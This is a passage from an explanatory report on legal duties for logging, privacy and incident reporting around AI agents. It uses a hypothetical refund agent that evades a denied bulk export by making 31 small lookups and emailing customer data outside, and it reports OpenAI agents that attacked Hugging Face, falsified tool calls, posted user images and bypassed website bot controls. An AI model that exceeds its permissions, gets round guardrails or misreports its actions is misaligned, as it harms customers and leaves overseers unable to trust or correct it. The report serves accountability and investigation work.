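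NIST's older catalogue of security controls, Special Publication 800-53, is more useful as a checklist. Its audit controls call for entries that show what happened, when and where it happened, its source, its outcome, and which people or programs were involved. A denial fits under "outcome". Other controls protect logs from unauthorised changes and deletion. US federal agencies have to apply the catalogue to their information systems, but private companies only have to if a contract or another law requires it.

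Singapore published a Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. It recommends that organisations limit what agents can access, require human approval at important points, give agents traceable identities, and monitor them after deployment, with most attention to high-risk actions. It also warns that people may approve requests out of habit. Unlike the AI Act, the framework is specific to agents, but it is voluntary.

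Guidance can still matter after an incident. If the retailer had told customers that it followed Singapore's framework, an investigator could compare that statement with the retailer's records and ask why nobody was monitoring the email tool. Otherwise, departing from the framework shows only that the retailer did less than a government recommended.

### Sector rules that already cover agents

The Security Rule of HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, requires hospitals, insurers and their contractors to record and examine activity in systems that hold electronic patient data. The requirement applies to the system, so it covers access by an AI agent as well as by a nurse. The rule also requires a unique identifier for each user. If a hospital ran an agent through a nurse's account, the access log would list the nurse as the user, and an investigator could blame the wrong party.

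The rule doesn't list which events to record. Hospitals must keep required documentation for six years, but the rule doesn't make clear whether this includes every raw access log. An investigator may therefore find a hospital's audit log policy from six years ago but not the logs from that time.

Finance has stricter rules on record integrity. Under Rule 17a-4 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, broker-dealers, the firms that trade securities for customers or themselves, must keep their business communications for three years and some other records for six. These communications would include an agent's emails to clients about their trades. The firm must store electronic records either in a form that nobody can overwrite or in a system whose audit trail can recreate the original after any change or deletion. These storage requirements are close to the tamper-evidence that Article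 12 does not require. But the rule covers the messages and not how the agent came to write them, so even a complete archive of emails could fail to show why the agent sent them.

EU law requires firms that use high-frequency trading algorithms to keep time-sequenced records of every order they place, including cancelled ones, for five years. This also applies when an AI agent places the orders. But an order that the firm's own guardrail blocked before it reached the market was arguably never placed, so the records may omit it.

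UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver steering, requires a dedicated data store. It records when the system was switched on or off, asked the driver to take over, began an emergency manoeuvre or detected a collision. Each entry includes the time and the software version, and the manufacturer must protect the store from manipulation.

After a crash, these entries help show whether the driver or the system was in control. They don't explain why the system misjudged another car, and the regulation doesn't require them to. An equivalent record of handovers would be useful in agent logs. It would show when a person approved an action, what the approval covered, and when the agent resumed acting alone.

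### China, South Korea and US states

Several other AI and data laws require records that could help an investigator, but they don't set out what an agent's log must contain.

China's Cybersecurity Law requires network operators, a category that includes most companies with online services, to keep network logs for at least six months. These logs would cover traffic to and from an agent but show little about what the agent sent or why. Under China's labelling rules, in force since September 2025, a service that leaves the visible label off AI-generated content at a user's request must log who received the content and keep that log for the same period.

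South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, though the government said it would wait at least a year before imposing fines. Companies that offer "high-impact" AI, in fields such as health care, hiring and lending, must keep documents showing what they did to make it safe and reliable. These documents could show that a company planned to supervise its AI agent, but not what the agent did at a particular time.

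Since October 2025, California has required employers to keep data from automated decision systems for four years, including data about applicants and the results of the decisions. A company that used the same recruitment agent in California and France would therefore have a specific duty to retain its hiring data in California now, but none under the AI Act until December 2027. Another California law, SB 53, requires safety frameworks and incident reports from developers of the most advanced models, but doesn't prescribe logs for customers' agents.

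### The binding rules compared

The table covers binding rules and shows their status in December 2026.

| Rule | Who is bound | What is recorded | How long | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 12 | Providers of high-risk systems | Events relevant to risk, modification and monitoring | Logging capability for the system's lifetime | No; from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 19 | Providers of high-risk systems | System-generated logs under their control | At least 6 months | No; same dates |
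| AI Act, Article 26(6) | Deployers of high-risk systems | System-generated logs under their control | At least 6 months | No; same dates |
| HIPAA Security Rule | US health-care organisations and contractors | Activity in systems with electronic patient data | 6 years for required documentation; unclear for raw logs | Yes |
| SEC Rule 17a-4 | US broker-dealers | Business communications and other listed records | Mostly 3 or 6 years | Yes |
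| EU rules on algorithmic trading | High-frequency trading firms | All orders placed, including cancelled ones | 5 years | Yes |
| UN Regulation No. 157 | Makers of cars with automated lane keeping | Changes of control, emergencies, collisions, failures | Capacity for about 6 months of use | Yes, in countries that apply it |
| China's Cybersecurity Law | Network operators | Network activity and security events | At least 6 months | Yes |
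| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Companies offering high-impact AI | Documents on safety measures | Not fixed in the Act itself | Yes; fines deferred |
| California employment rules | Employers | Data from automated decision systems | 4 years | Yes |

### What compliance proves

Suppose Article 12 already applied and the retailer's agent screened job applicants. The agent collected 3,100 applications in batches of 100 and emailed them to an outside address. If the log contained the 31 permitted lookups but no email, a regulator might well find a breach, since sending applicants' data outside the company is plainly relevant to risk. If the retailer then logged each call to the email tool, but recorded only a time and the word "sent", it would have a better case that it complied. The investigator still wouldn't know who received the data or what the message contained.

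Part of the difficulty is choosing which events are relevant before anything has gone wrong. OpenAI's agents used a store for software packages to exchange messages. A provider listing events to log a month earlier might reasonably have treated writes to that store as routine and recorded only a daily total. That choice could have been defensible under Article 12, but the log would have been nearly useless for tracing which agents told others how to attack Hugging Face.

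Each logging duty also applies to a single company, while an incident often involves several. The provider, the deployer, the guardrail vendor and the mail host could each meet all their duties and still use different identifiers and clocks. None of the three AI Act articles requires them to make their logs match.

Compliance with logging requirements is even weaker evidence that a system was safe. A log can record an unauthorised action without preventing it, as AISI's transcripts did. A presumption of conformity with a logging standard would concern how the system keeps records, and an agent that deleted the wrong files could still keep good records. Conversely, an operator that failed to keep its logs may have broken the law even if its agent did no harm.

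Investigators can use these rules when they request records. A company can't easily claim that a record doesn't exist if the law required the company to create it, and a request that cites a specific article is harder to dismiss than a general request for "all logs". The request should also ask for what the law leaves out, including the full parameters, the denials, the reasoning traces and any copy held outside the company's control.

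## Limits that privacy law sets on logging

A company asked for guardrail logs may say, sometimes correctly, that privacy law required it to delete them or never allowed it to collect them. Investigators want full prompts, tool results and identities kept for years, because nobody can know in advance which entry will matter. However, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a company to have a purpose and a legal basis for storing personal data, to store only what that purpose requires, and to delete the data when the purpose ends.

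Agent logs contain a lot of personal data. The refund agent's transcript holds a customer's complaint, 3,100 customer records and the text of an email. Ezell and colleagues note that voluntary incident databases usually omit reasoning traces because the traces may be sensitive. AWS lists logging personal data in reasoning traces as a common mistake.

### The GDPR's principles

If the retailer has customers in the EU, it could define the purpose of its guardrail log as detecting and investigating misuse of its systems. Its legal basis would be a legal obligation if some law required the log. Otherwise it would probably be "legitimate interests", a basis with three conditions: the interest is lawful and real, the logging is necessary for it, and the interests of the people in the log do not outweigh it. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy authorities,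 applied the same test to AI models in a December 2024 opinion and gave improving cybersecurity as an example of a suitable interest. Consent would be a poor basis because a customer could withdraw it.

The GDPR also requires companies to keep personal data secure, which is a reason to keep a log. The CNIL's *Délibération no 2021-122 du 14 octobre 2021 portant adoption d'une recommandation* (2021), guidance from France's privacy authority, treats logging as part of that duty. It recommends that whenever someone creates, reads, changes or deletes personal data, the log should record who did it, when, the type of operation, and a reference to the data. It advises against copying the data itself into the log.

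The entry for one of the refund agent's lookups would then contain 100 customer numbers but no names or addresses. That is enough to work out whom to warn, provided those customers are still in the database. If the retailer has since changed or deleted a customer's record, investigators can no longer tell from the number what the agent obtained.

The recommendation isn't binding, and it covers application logs but not logs from firewalls and similar equipment. It also assumes that the user is a person. When the user is an agent, the employee or customer it acts for still has privacy rights, although the agent has none.

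### How long a log may last

The CNIL recommends keeping logs for six months to a year. A company may keep them longer for internal control, usually for up to three years, if it can show that misuse of the data would seriously endanger people and has written procedures for investigating misuse. It may keep logs even longer where a law sets a longer period, or where it needs to analyse an actual or suspected attack. It should document its reasons, and the time limit for prosecuting an offence isn't a sufficient reason by itself.

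A log's age can also limit who may use it. Université Toulouse Capitole (2023) keeps its logs for up to a year but bars itself from using them after three months, except on an official request or in anonymous form. Without an official request, an internal investigator who started in the fourth month after an incident could use its logs only in anonymous form, even though the full records still existed.

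### Access and erasure

People have a right to a copy of their personal data and to information about its use. In its 2023 *Pankki S* judgment, the EU's Court of Justice held that this right covers log data showing when and why a bank's staff had consulted a customer's data. The customer could not normally demand the names of employees who had acted on the bank's instructions. A customer of the retailer could similarly ask when the agent looked up their record. The retailer couldn't answer if the log entry contained only "100 records".

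The right of access can support keeping logs longer. The CNIL cites the 2009 *Rijkeboer* case, which concerned how long a Dutch city had to keep records of who had received a resident's data. The court found one year too short where the city kept the underlying data much longer, unless keeping the records longer would be an excessive burden.

People can also demand erasure, for example when a company no longer needs their data. The two exceptions that matter most to investigators let the company keep data that EU or national law requires it to keep, and data it needs to establish, exercise or defend legal claims. Both cover only the data necessary for those purposes. If one of the 3,100 customers asked for erasure during the investigation, the retailer could keep the entry showing that the agent had read that customer's record, but it couldn't use the incident to justify keeping the customer's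 marketing profile.

### Employees in the log

Some of the best evidence about human approval also records how people work. For example, a manager could rank staff by speed or attentiveness based on how long they take to respond to approval prompts.

The CNIL says that companies must tell users that the log exists, what it contains and how long it is kept, and warns that using security logs for another purpose may be unlawful. National employment law often adds conditions. In Germany, for example, a works council has a say when an employer introduces technology that can monitor employees' behaviour. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), a case about an employer that read a worker's messages, the European Court of Human Rights listed what courts should examine, including prior notice, the extent of the monitoring, the employer's reasons and whether less intrusive means would have worked.

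These rules allow the retailer to find out who used the shared support-desk account on 3 November, but make it risky to read every employee's approvals for the whole year looking for careless ones. An investigator should start with the episode and widen the search only for a reason they can write down.

### Minimum periods and the duty to delete

If the AI Act's six-month minimum applied to the refund agent, each law would seem to make an exception for the other. The right to erasure has an exception for data that a law requires a company to keep, and the AI Act's minimum has one for data-protection law. The most workable reading treats each log field separately. Under that reading, the minimum applies to the fields that make the log useful for spotting risks and monitoring the system, and the GDPR governs all other fields from the first day.

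The table shows one defensible arrangement. It assumes that no incident has come to light.

| Field | Personal data? | First six months | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time, agent, action, rule, version, result, reason | Yes, while linked to a person | Keep | Keep without the links |
| Support-desk account and ticket number | Yes, for staff and the customer | Keep as codes, with the names stored separately | Delete the list of names |
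| Customer numbers in each lookup | Yes | Keep | Reduce to a count |
| Contents of the 3,100 records | Yes | Don't copy into the log | Nothing to delete |
| Text of the ticket and the email | Yes, possibly including health details | Keep encrypted, for a shorter period | Already deleted |
| Reasoning trace | Yes, if it repeats any of the above | Same as the text | Already deleted |
| Amount and date of a refund | Yes | Keep in the accounts | Keep as long as tax law requires |

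Under this arrangement, the retailer would not have the complete tool results that a replay needs. It could justify keeping full transcripts for a few weeks to allow replays, but the case for this weakens with each month that passes without an incident.

### The dispute over ChatGPT logs

Courts can override a company's deletion rules, as OpenAI found when the New York Times and other publishers sued it for copyright infringement. The publishers wanted ChatGPT's logs as evidence of how often it reproduced their articles. In January 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to order OpenAI to keep everything, but asked whether it could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. OpenAI gave no assurance that it would.

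Wang (2025) ordered OpenAI on 13 May, in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, to preserve and segregate all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even where a user had requested deletion or a privacy law required it. Three days later Wang denied a request to reconsider, and Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), Stein called it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright. If they did, the remaining chats would have understated the amount of infringement.

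According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order covered users of ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team, and businesses that called OpenAI's models from their own software. It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu, or businesses with zero-retention agreements, whose data OpenAI had never stored. The order would have covered a refund agent built on OpenAI's models by a business without such an agreement.

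The parties then agreed to narrow the order. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended the general duty to preserve new data on 26 September 2025. OpenAI had to keep what it had already set aside, except data from requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to keep preserving logs from accounts linked to about 90 listed web domains, wherever the users were.

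The European exception removed a legal problem. Under the GDPR, only EU or member state law can create the kind of "legal obligation" that justifies storing data, so an American order would not have been enough. The exception also means that the preserved logs contain little information about European users.

A second dispute concerned what OpenAI had to hand over. The publishers asked for 120 million conversations, and OpenAI offered a sample of 20 million with identifying details removed. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) reports that the sample was random, covered December 2022 to November 2024 and excluded business and education accounts. In October 2025, OpenAI proposed to search the sample and produce only the conversations that involved the publishers' work. OpenAI (2025) argued that, by the publishers' own account, only 0.001% to 0.006%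 of the sample was potentially relevant, or 200 to 1,200 conversations.

Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample, and Stein upheld this on 5 January 2026. National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) sets out the reasoning. Conversations that did not reproduce an article could still bear on OpenAI's fair use defence. The smaller sample, the removal of identities and a protective order gave users enough privacy, and no rule required the court to choose the least intrusive method. The full sample is also statistically useful, because nobody can calculate how often a system misbehaves from a set that contains only the misbehaviour, especially if the system's owner chose the search terms.

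OpenAI says in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* that it complied and that access controls limit what the Times can copy. De-identifying the sample may have removed too much for the publishers' purposes. Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT*, reports an allegation that the sample was so heavily redacted that the court called it unusable.

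Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs from before the company began filtering out copied text. *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) describes these conversations as anonymous and recently discovered, and says privacy safeguards were still to be negotiated.

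In July the publishers accused OpenAI of hiding and destroying evidence and asked the court to punish it (ABC News, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*, 2026). They say an engineer's testimony revealed that OpenAI had built a database of about 78 million anonymised conversations before the lawsuit. If so, OpenAI's argument that anonymising logs would be burdensome looks much weaker. OpenAI rejects the accusations and cites the protection of its users (24matins, *La guerre du copyright entre la presse américain et OpenAI*, 2026). OpenAI's chronology of the case, which runs to 30 October, lists no ruling on the request. The main question, fair use, was also still undecided at the start of November (Rijo, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, 2026).

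### What each privacy measure costs the investigator

| Measure | Effect on privacy | Cost to the investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Redaction at write time | The data never enters the log | Permanent loss of whatever the filter removed |
| Pseudonyms | Readers of the log see codes, not names | Delay; total loss of identities if the list of names is gone |
| Separate encrypted storage with key deletion | Content becomes unreadable on a set date | Full content before that date, none after it |
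| Hash in place of content | The log holds no readable text | Can confirm a suspected text but can't read an unknown one |
| Tiered access | Few people can read the content | Time and paperwork; a refusal is possible |
| Short retention, extended on suspicion | Most data disappears quickly | Loss of anything older than the period when suspicion arises |

Redaction is the riskiest of these for an investigation because the retailer has to choose what to mask before it knows which details will matter. A filter that masks every email address would also mask the outside address the refund agent sent the data to. The retailer could exempt the recipients of outgoing messages, but it would have to think of this before the incident.

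Hashes work well when another copy exists. If the police found the email on a suspect's computer, the retailer could hash the text and check whether the result matched the hash in the log.

Short retention works only if someone notices trouble before the transcripts are deleted. The retailer could have its software hold a transcript automatically whenever the guardrail denies something. If about 10% of sessions included a denial, as at Gusto, the retailer would keep about a tenth of its transcripts for longer. This would have saved the refund agent's transcript, but not that of an agent that asked for 100 records at a time from the start and so was never denied. *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* (Maatman, Donoho and Ryan, 2025) advises companies to build systems that can pause deletion by user, region or product, so that a court order or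 an incident doesn't force them to keep everything.

For most deployers, tiered access and separate encrypted storage seems the best compromise. The CNIL recommends keeping logs outside the main system, in storage where applications can add entries but not overwrite them, and giving access only to those who strictly need it. OpenAI describes a similar arrangement for the chats it had to preserve, which only a small, audited legal and security team can open.

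### Why a hash or pseudonym may still be personal data

Under the GDPR, data is personal if someone can reasonably link it to a person, directly or with additional information. A pseudonym is therefore personal data as long as the retailer has the list that connects pseudonyms to names.

A plain hash often fails to hide an identifier. If a retailer replaces each six-digit customer number with its hash, anyone with the log can recover every number, because an ordinary laptop can hash all one million possible numbers in about a second and match the results to the log. Each customer also gets the same hash every time, so a reader can follow one person through the log without knowing their name.

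Adding a secret key to the hash calculation stops outsiders from guessing the original data, but the retailer holds the key and can still do so. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the Court of Justice held that pseudonymised data is personal data for a recipient only if that recipient could reasonably identify someone from it. An outside investigator who receives only keyed hashes may therefore be free of many GDPR duties, but not if the investigator also receives the customer database and the key.

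Removing names from free text is even less reliable, because people describe themselves in what they write. *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats*, a critical commentary on the sample order, argues that someone can trace a significant part of almost any large "anonymised" dataset back to individuals. This is a strong generalisation, but chat logs and agent transcripts are among the datasets it fits best.

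### Deleting data from a tamper-evident log

Erasure seems impossible in a hash chain, because it would break the check. The usual solution is to keep personal data out of the chained entries:

1. The software encrypts the personal content and stores it outside the log.
2. It combines the content with a long random number, called a salt, and hashes the two together.
3. It writes this hash into the log entry, beside the time, the rule and the decision, and chains the entry as usual.
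4. When deletion is due, it destroys the encryption key, the salt and the stored content.

The chain still verifies, because no entry has changed. Before the deletion, an investigator can read the content and check it against the hash. Afterwards, the investigator can still establish that the guardrail allowed a lookup at 14:03, but not whose records the agent read. The salt prevents the guessing attack. If it is 128 bits long, an attacker would have about 3.4 × 10^38 possible salts to try for each customer number.

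The retailer has to destroy every copy of the key and the salt, including those in backups. It also needs a separate key for each customer so that it can erase one customer's data without losing the data of the other 99 in the same lookup. In its 2018 guidance on blockchains, the CNIL considered destroying such secrets to be close to erasure, but did not treat the two as legally equivalent.

Deletion can also be a cover for removing evidence, so the software should add an entry to the chain for each deletion, recording the time, the person or rule responsible and the entries affected. If the retailer learned of the leak on 1 December and destroyed the keys for 3 November the next day, the chain would show when it destroyed them.

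### Whether to keep anything at all

The best argument for a zero-retention agreement with a provider is that every other protection depends on someone keeping a promise. OpenAI told users that it would remove deleted chats within 30 days, but a court then ordered it to keep them. The order didn't affect zero-retention customers because there was nothing to preserve. Ryan Kriger, a lecturer quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*, said that companies that "really cared about privacy" wouldn't collect all this data.

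People other than investigators may also read stored logs. In September 2026, two users brought a proposed class action alleging that outside companies' staff had reviewed millions of ChatGPT conversations without consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. Most logs are also irrelevant to the case they are kept for. On the figures OpenAI gave the court, at least 99.994% of the sample had nothing to do with copied articles.

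The best argument against zero retention is that it often exposes people who did not choose it. The retailer would sign the agreement, but the leak would harm the 3,100 customers whose data got out. Without a record of the lookups, the retailer could not identify those customers, so it would have to warn every customer or none. A customer who lost money would have little chance of proving where the data came from. Having no records also benefits a company that expects to be at fault.

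This objection is much weaker when the deployer keeps its own records. A provider serving thousands of companies accumulates data about millions of people it has no dealings with, while each deployer needs only its own agents' records and already holds most of the personal data in them. Zero retention at the provider is therefore easy to defend for a chatbot that only answers questions or an agent whose deployer stores the transcripts, but hard to defend for an agent that can read or send other people's data when nobody keeps even a list of the data it accessed. A retailer that signs a zero-retention agreement should be storing transcripts itself before the agent handles its first ticket.

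## Using logs in mandatory incident reports

A retailer that has stored its transcripts may need them within days of discovering a leak, because several laws require a first incident report long before an investigation is likely to finish. These laws differ in which incidents they cover, who has to report them and when the reporting period starts.

### The main regimes

The table shows the position in December 2026.

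| Regime and status | Who reports, and to whom | Trigger | Deadline | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73; little practical effect before December 2027 | Provider of a high-risk system, to the national authority where the incident occurred | Serious incident | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | No list in the article; the Commission has drafted a template |
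| AI Act, Article 55; in force | Provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk, to the AI Office | Serious incident | "Without undue delay" | Relevant information and possible corrective measures |
| Code of Practice; voluntary | Signatories, to the AI Office | Serious incident, including a serious cybersecurity breach | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | Dates, harm, victims, chain of events, model, response; root cause later |
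| California's SB 53; in force | Developer of a frontier model, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Date, why it qualifies, plain description, whether the model was in internal use |
| New York's RAISE Act; from 1 January 2027 | Developer of a frontier model, to an office in the Department of Financial Services | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | Much the same as California |
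| GDPR, Article 33; in force | Organisation responsible for the data, to the privacy authority | Personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours | Type of breach, approximate numbers, likely consequences, measures |
| NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive; in force through national laws | Companies in listed sectors, to the national cybersecurity team or authority | Significant incident | Warning in 24 hours, notification in 72, final report a month later | Suspected malice, severity, impact, then root cause |
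| DORA, the EU's digital resilience law for finance; in force | Financial firms, to their supervisor | Major technology incident | 4 hours after classifying it as major, and at most 24 after awareness; later reports follow | Impact, then root cause and costs |

Article 73 will probably bind almost nobody before December 2027, although the Future of Life Institute's *Article 73* page gives 2 August 2026 as the article's start date. The duty falls only on providers of high-risk systems, and the 2026 amendment postponed the rules for those systems until at least December 2027.

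The European Commission published draft guidance on Article 73, together with the template, in September 2025. A Commission proposal from late that year still listed the guidance as in preparation. In the draft, the Commission interprets the law's phrase "directly or indirectly" broadly. If an AI system misreads a medical scan and a doctor relies on it, the resulting harm can count as indirect even though the doctor made the final decision. On that reading, a log entry showing that a person approved an agent's action would not take the incident outside Article 73.

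### Which incidents count

The AI Act's definition of a serious incident covers four kinds of harm: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU-law duties that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Hacking is not on the list, so under the Act alone a provider could dispute whether stolen source code is serious harm to property. The Code of Practice removes much of that doubt for its signatories because it sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. It also requires updates at least every four weeks until an incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that.

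California's definition is narrower. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and death or injury caused by stolen model weights or loss of control of a model. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to elicit it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The Hugging Face attack injured nobody, so the deception category is most likely to fit. Some agents falsified tool calls in their own transcripts, and the benchmark tested hacking, not deception of OpenAI. It is debatable whether small tests of falsification show a materially higher catastrophic risk. A log of allowed and denied actions would hardly help show whether the model deceived its developer, because the evidence for that is in the transcripts and reasoning traces.

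The GDPR, NIS2 and DORA apply whether or not AI is involved, and for most deployers they matter more than the AI laws. The retailer would have to report under the GDPR but not under any of the AI regimes, because the refund agent isn't high-risk and the retailer develops no frontier model. NIS2 covers online marketplaces but generally not a shop that sells only its own goods. DORA would apply if a bank ran the same agent.

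The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) published a common reporting framework in February 2025 for incidents that no law covers or that several laws cover. Using the framework is voluntary, but a report that follows it must address seven of its 29 criteria. It doesn't set a deadline or specify an authority to report to. A company that stores its incident data in the framework's categories can reuse most of it in different reports, and researchers can compare incidents across countries.

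### Filling in the report from a guardrail log

Time is the easiest field to fill in from a log. The refund agent's log shows that the export was denied at 14:02:11 on 3 November. But the log only records the times of decisions, and a report may also need to state when the harm began and when the company found out. The time of the email must come from the mail server.

Guardrail logs usually contain only part of the system version. A good decision record includes the policy version but often lacks the versions of the model, scaffolding and tools. The system version can determine whether a model developer has to report at all, since some reporting duties depend on whether the model was on the market.

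A report that describes the action using only the guardrail's log should state that the guardrail permitted 31 lookups, not that the agent read 3,100 records.

The number of affected people is harder to establish. The parameters may show 31 batches of 100 records each, but if the batches overlapped, fewer than 3,100 customers were affected. The GDPR accepts approximate figures, so "up to 3,100" is a good first answer.

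A guardrail log contains almost nothing about harm. Evidence of fraud comes from customers, banks and the police. But the GDPR requires the retailer to describe the *likely* consequences, and to do that it mainly needs to know which fields the agent read. Names and order histories could help a fraudster write convincing messages, while payment details could lead directly to theft.

A report usually needs much less proof of a causal link than a court does. Article 73 requires a report once the provider has established a link between the system and the incident or "the reasonable likelihood of such a link". The deadline runs from awareness of the incident, so it can expire before the provider has established either. The lookups, the mail server's entry and a match between the leaked data and the email would easily show a reasonable likelihood, so resampling can wait for a later report.

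The log is useful again for corrective measures. If the retailer adds a rule for the email tool, later entries can show that the new policy version is in force and denies test messages. They can't show whether anyone deleted the leaked data or whether the affected customers received a warning.

### When the clock starts

Most of the deadlines run from awareness or discovery, not from the incident itself. The European Data Protection Board considers a company aware of a breach once the company is reasonably certain that a security incident has compromised personal data. The company may investigate briefly to determine this.

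The retailer's log held all 32 entries on the afternoon of 3 November, but if nobody had read them, nobody could be certain there had been a breach, and the GDPR's 72-hour reporting period probably didn't start that day. The GDPR also requires suitable security measures, so a regulator could treat four weeks of unread warnings as a separate failure.

The answer could change if an employee opened the denial on 4 November and closed it without checking what the agent did next. A regulator could argue that the retailer had enough information to investigate and that its reporting clock started soon afterwards. The employee could reply, reasonably, that most denials are false alarms and that this one showed a blocked request, not a leak. Investigators can test both arguments if they save the access log of the guardrail's console, which may show who opened the entry, when, and whether they also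 opened the 31 permissions.

Other laws define the starting point differently. California's 15-day deadline runs from discovery of the incident. New York's 72-hour deadline will run from when a developer determines that an incident has occurred or, if earlier, when it learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. Under Article 73, the deadline runs from when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware, so a deployer that delays telling the provider could use up the provider's time to report. Article 26 of the AI Act therefore requires deployers of high-risk systems to tell the provider about a serious incident immediately.

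### The refund agent under two regimes

If the retailer also runs a marketplace for other sellers, is large enough for NIS2 to cover it, and treats the leak as a significant incident, it has to report under both NIS2 and the GDPR.

| Time | Event | GDPR | NIS2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 November, from 14:02 | Denial, 31 lookups, email | Clock not running | Clock not running |
| 1 December, 09:00 | A bank reports that customers' details are circulating | Suspicion; brief investigation | Suspicion; brief investigation |
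| 1 December, 15:00 | Staff match the details to the lookups and the email | Clock starts | Clock starts |
| 2 December, 15:00 | 24 hours after awareness | Nothing due | Early warning due |
| 4 December, 15:00 | 72 hours after awareness | Notification due | Notification due |
| 4 January 2027 | One month after a notification sent on 4 December | Further details as they become available | Final report due |

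A cautious retailer would count from 09:00, since a regulator might think the bank's report was already convincing. If the agent were high-risk and Article 73 applied, the 15-day reporting period would end on 16 December.

The first task is still to preserve the logs, because the retailer's operational logs from 3 November could be deleted on 3 December, a day before the GDPR notification is due.

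The NIS2 early warning can be very short, but it has to state whether the retailer suspects an unlawful or malicious act. The retailer could write that it doesn't know yet and is checking the support ticket for planted instructions.

By 4 December, the retailer could reasonably report the following:

- On 3 November, an AI agent retrieved up to 3,100 customer records in 31 lookups.
- An email containing customer records then left the company for an outside address.
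- No guardrail checked the email tool, which the retailer has now disabled.
- The agent's reason for collecting the records is unknown.
- The retailer is still checking whether the agent sent other emails.

The retailer shouldn't write that its guardrail "prevented a bulk export", although the log contains a denial. That would be true of one request but would mislead the regulator about the outcome. Until the retailer has checked the mail server, it also shouldn't write that no other data left the company.

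The GDPR allows a company to provide information in phases, and Article 73 of the EU AI Act allows an incomplete first report. Companies should use this option instead of guessing at a cause. Anthropic withdrew its first explanation of its July incidents less than six weeks after giving it. A first report can list the records the company has and hasn't examined, so that a later correction doesn't look like a change of story.

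### Changing the system before authorities can examine it

Article 73 requires the provider to investigate a reported incident without delay. If the investigation would alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes, the provider must inform the authorities first, but the text doesn't require it to wait for their permission.

Resampling on a separate copy should normally be safe because it doesn't change the original system. Editing the live agent's instructions to see whether the behaviour stops is riskier, because if the provider saves no copy of the old instructions, nobody can later test whether they caused the behaviour. Replacing the model version, retuning a classifier or clearing an agent's stored memory carries the same risk.

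The wording covers investigations, but it is less clear whether it covers urgent repairs. A company shouldn't leave a dangerous agent running to preserve evidence, but the safest approach is to change only what is needed to stop the harm. The retailer can disconnect the email tool at once, then save the configuration, prompts and model version before it rebuilds anything.

A provider may also update an agent's model without changing the product name, so the retailer should ask its suppliers to suspend automatic updates, or at least to record them.

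### OpenAI's review of its own logs

Awareness is hardest to establish when a company has the relevant records but too many to read. In September 2026, two months after disclosing the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI was still searching its internal logs for other unwanted actions by its agents. *OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity* (Seetharaman, Satter and Horwitz, 2026) reported that the company expected the review to take months. By mid-September the review had turned up about 24 incidents, according to an estimate from someone who had been briefed on it, and the count was still rising. The company had notified dozens of outside organisations.

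On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that agents had posted images from ChatGPT users to image-hosting sites. *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents* (Mills, 2026) reports that there were 53 cases and that the links were not publicly listed. The images came from users who had not opted out of having their data used for training. OpenAI said it strips names and other identifying details from such data, but declined to tell Reuters whether the images showed real people. If an image identified someone in the EU, the GDPR's 72-hour rule could apply. A record of the upload would show the time and destination, but somebody would have to look at the image to know whether it contained personal data.

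An Australian case shows how the exact date of discovery can determine whether a report is on time. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that OpenAI's agents broke into a government health data portal in June, and that OpenAI discovered this in August and reported it on 10 September in an email to a general government inbox. The gap between discovery and notice was therefore between 10 and 40 days. The email would have met a 15-day deadline running from discovery only if OpenAI found the activity on or after 26 August.

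Outside researchers, not OpenAI, uncovered many of the incidents. In a case separate from the one Albanese described, the non-profit Transluce found that agents it linked to OpenAI had bypassed the controls that keep automated visitors off the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare's website. These researchers worked from traces left on other people's systems, so a target's records can reveal an incident before anyone has reviewed the agent's own transcript.

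A reporting deadline that starts at discovery also gives companies a reason not to look for incidents. Seetharaman and colleagues, citing two people familiar with the matter, report that OpenAI's investigation was locked down and shaped by lawyers. Reuters had earlier reported that lawyers discouraged investigators from extending the Hugging Face inquiry to other incidents. OpenAI denies this and says it will favour transparency "even when significance is uncertain" under a disclosure framework it published on 16 September.

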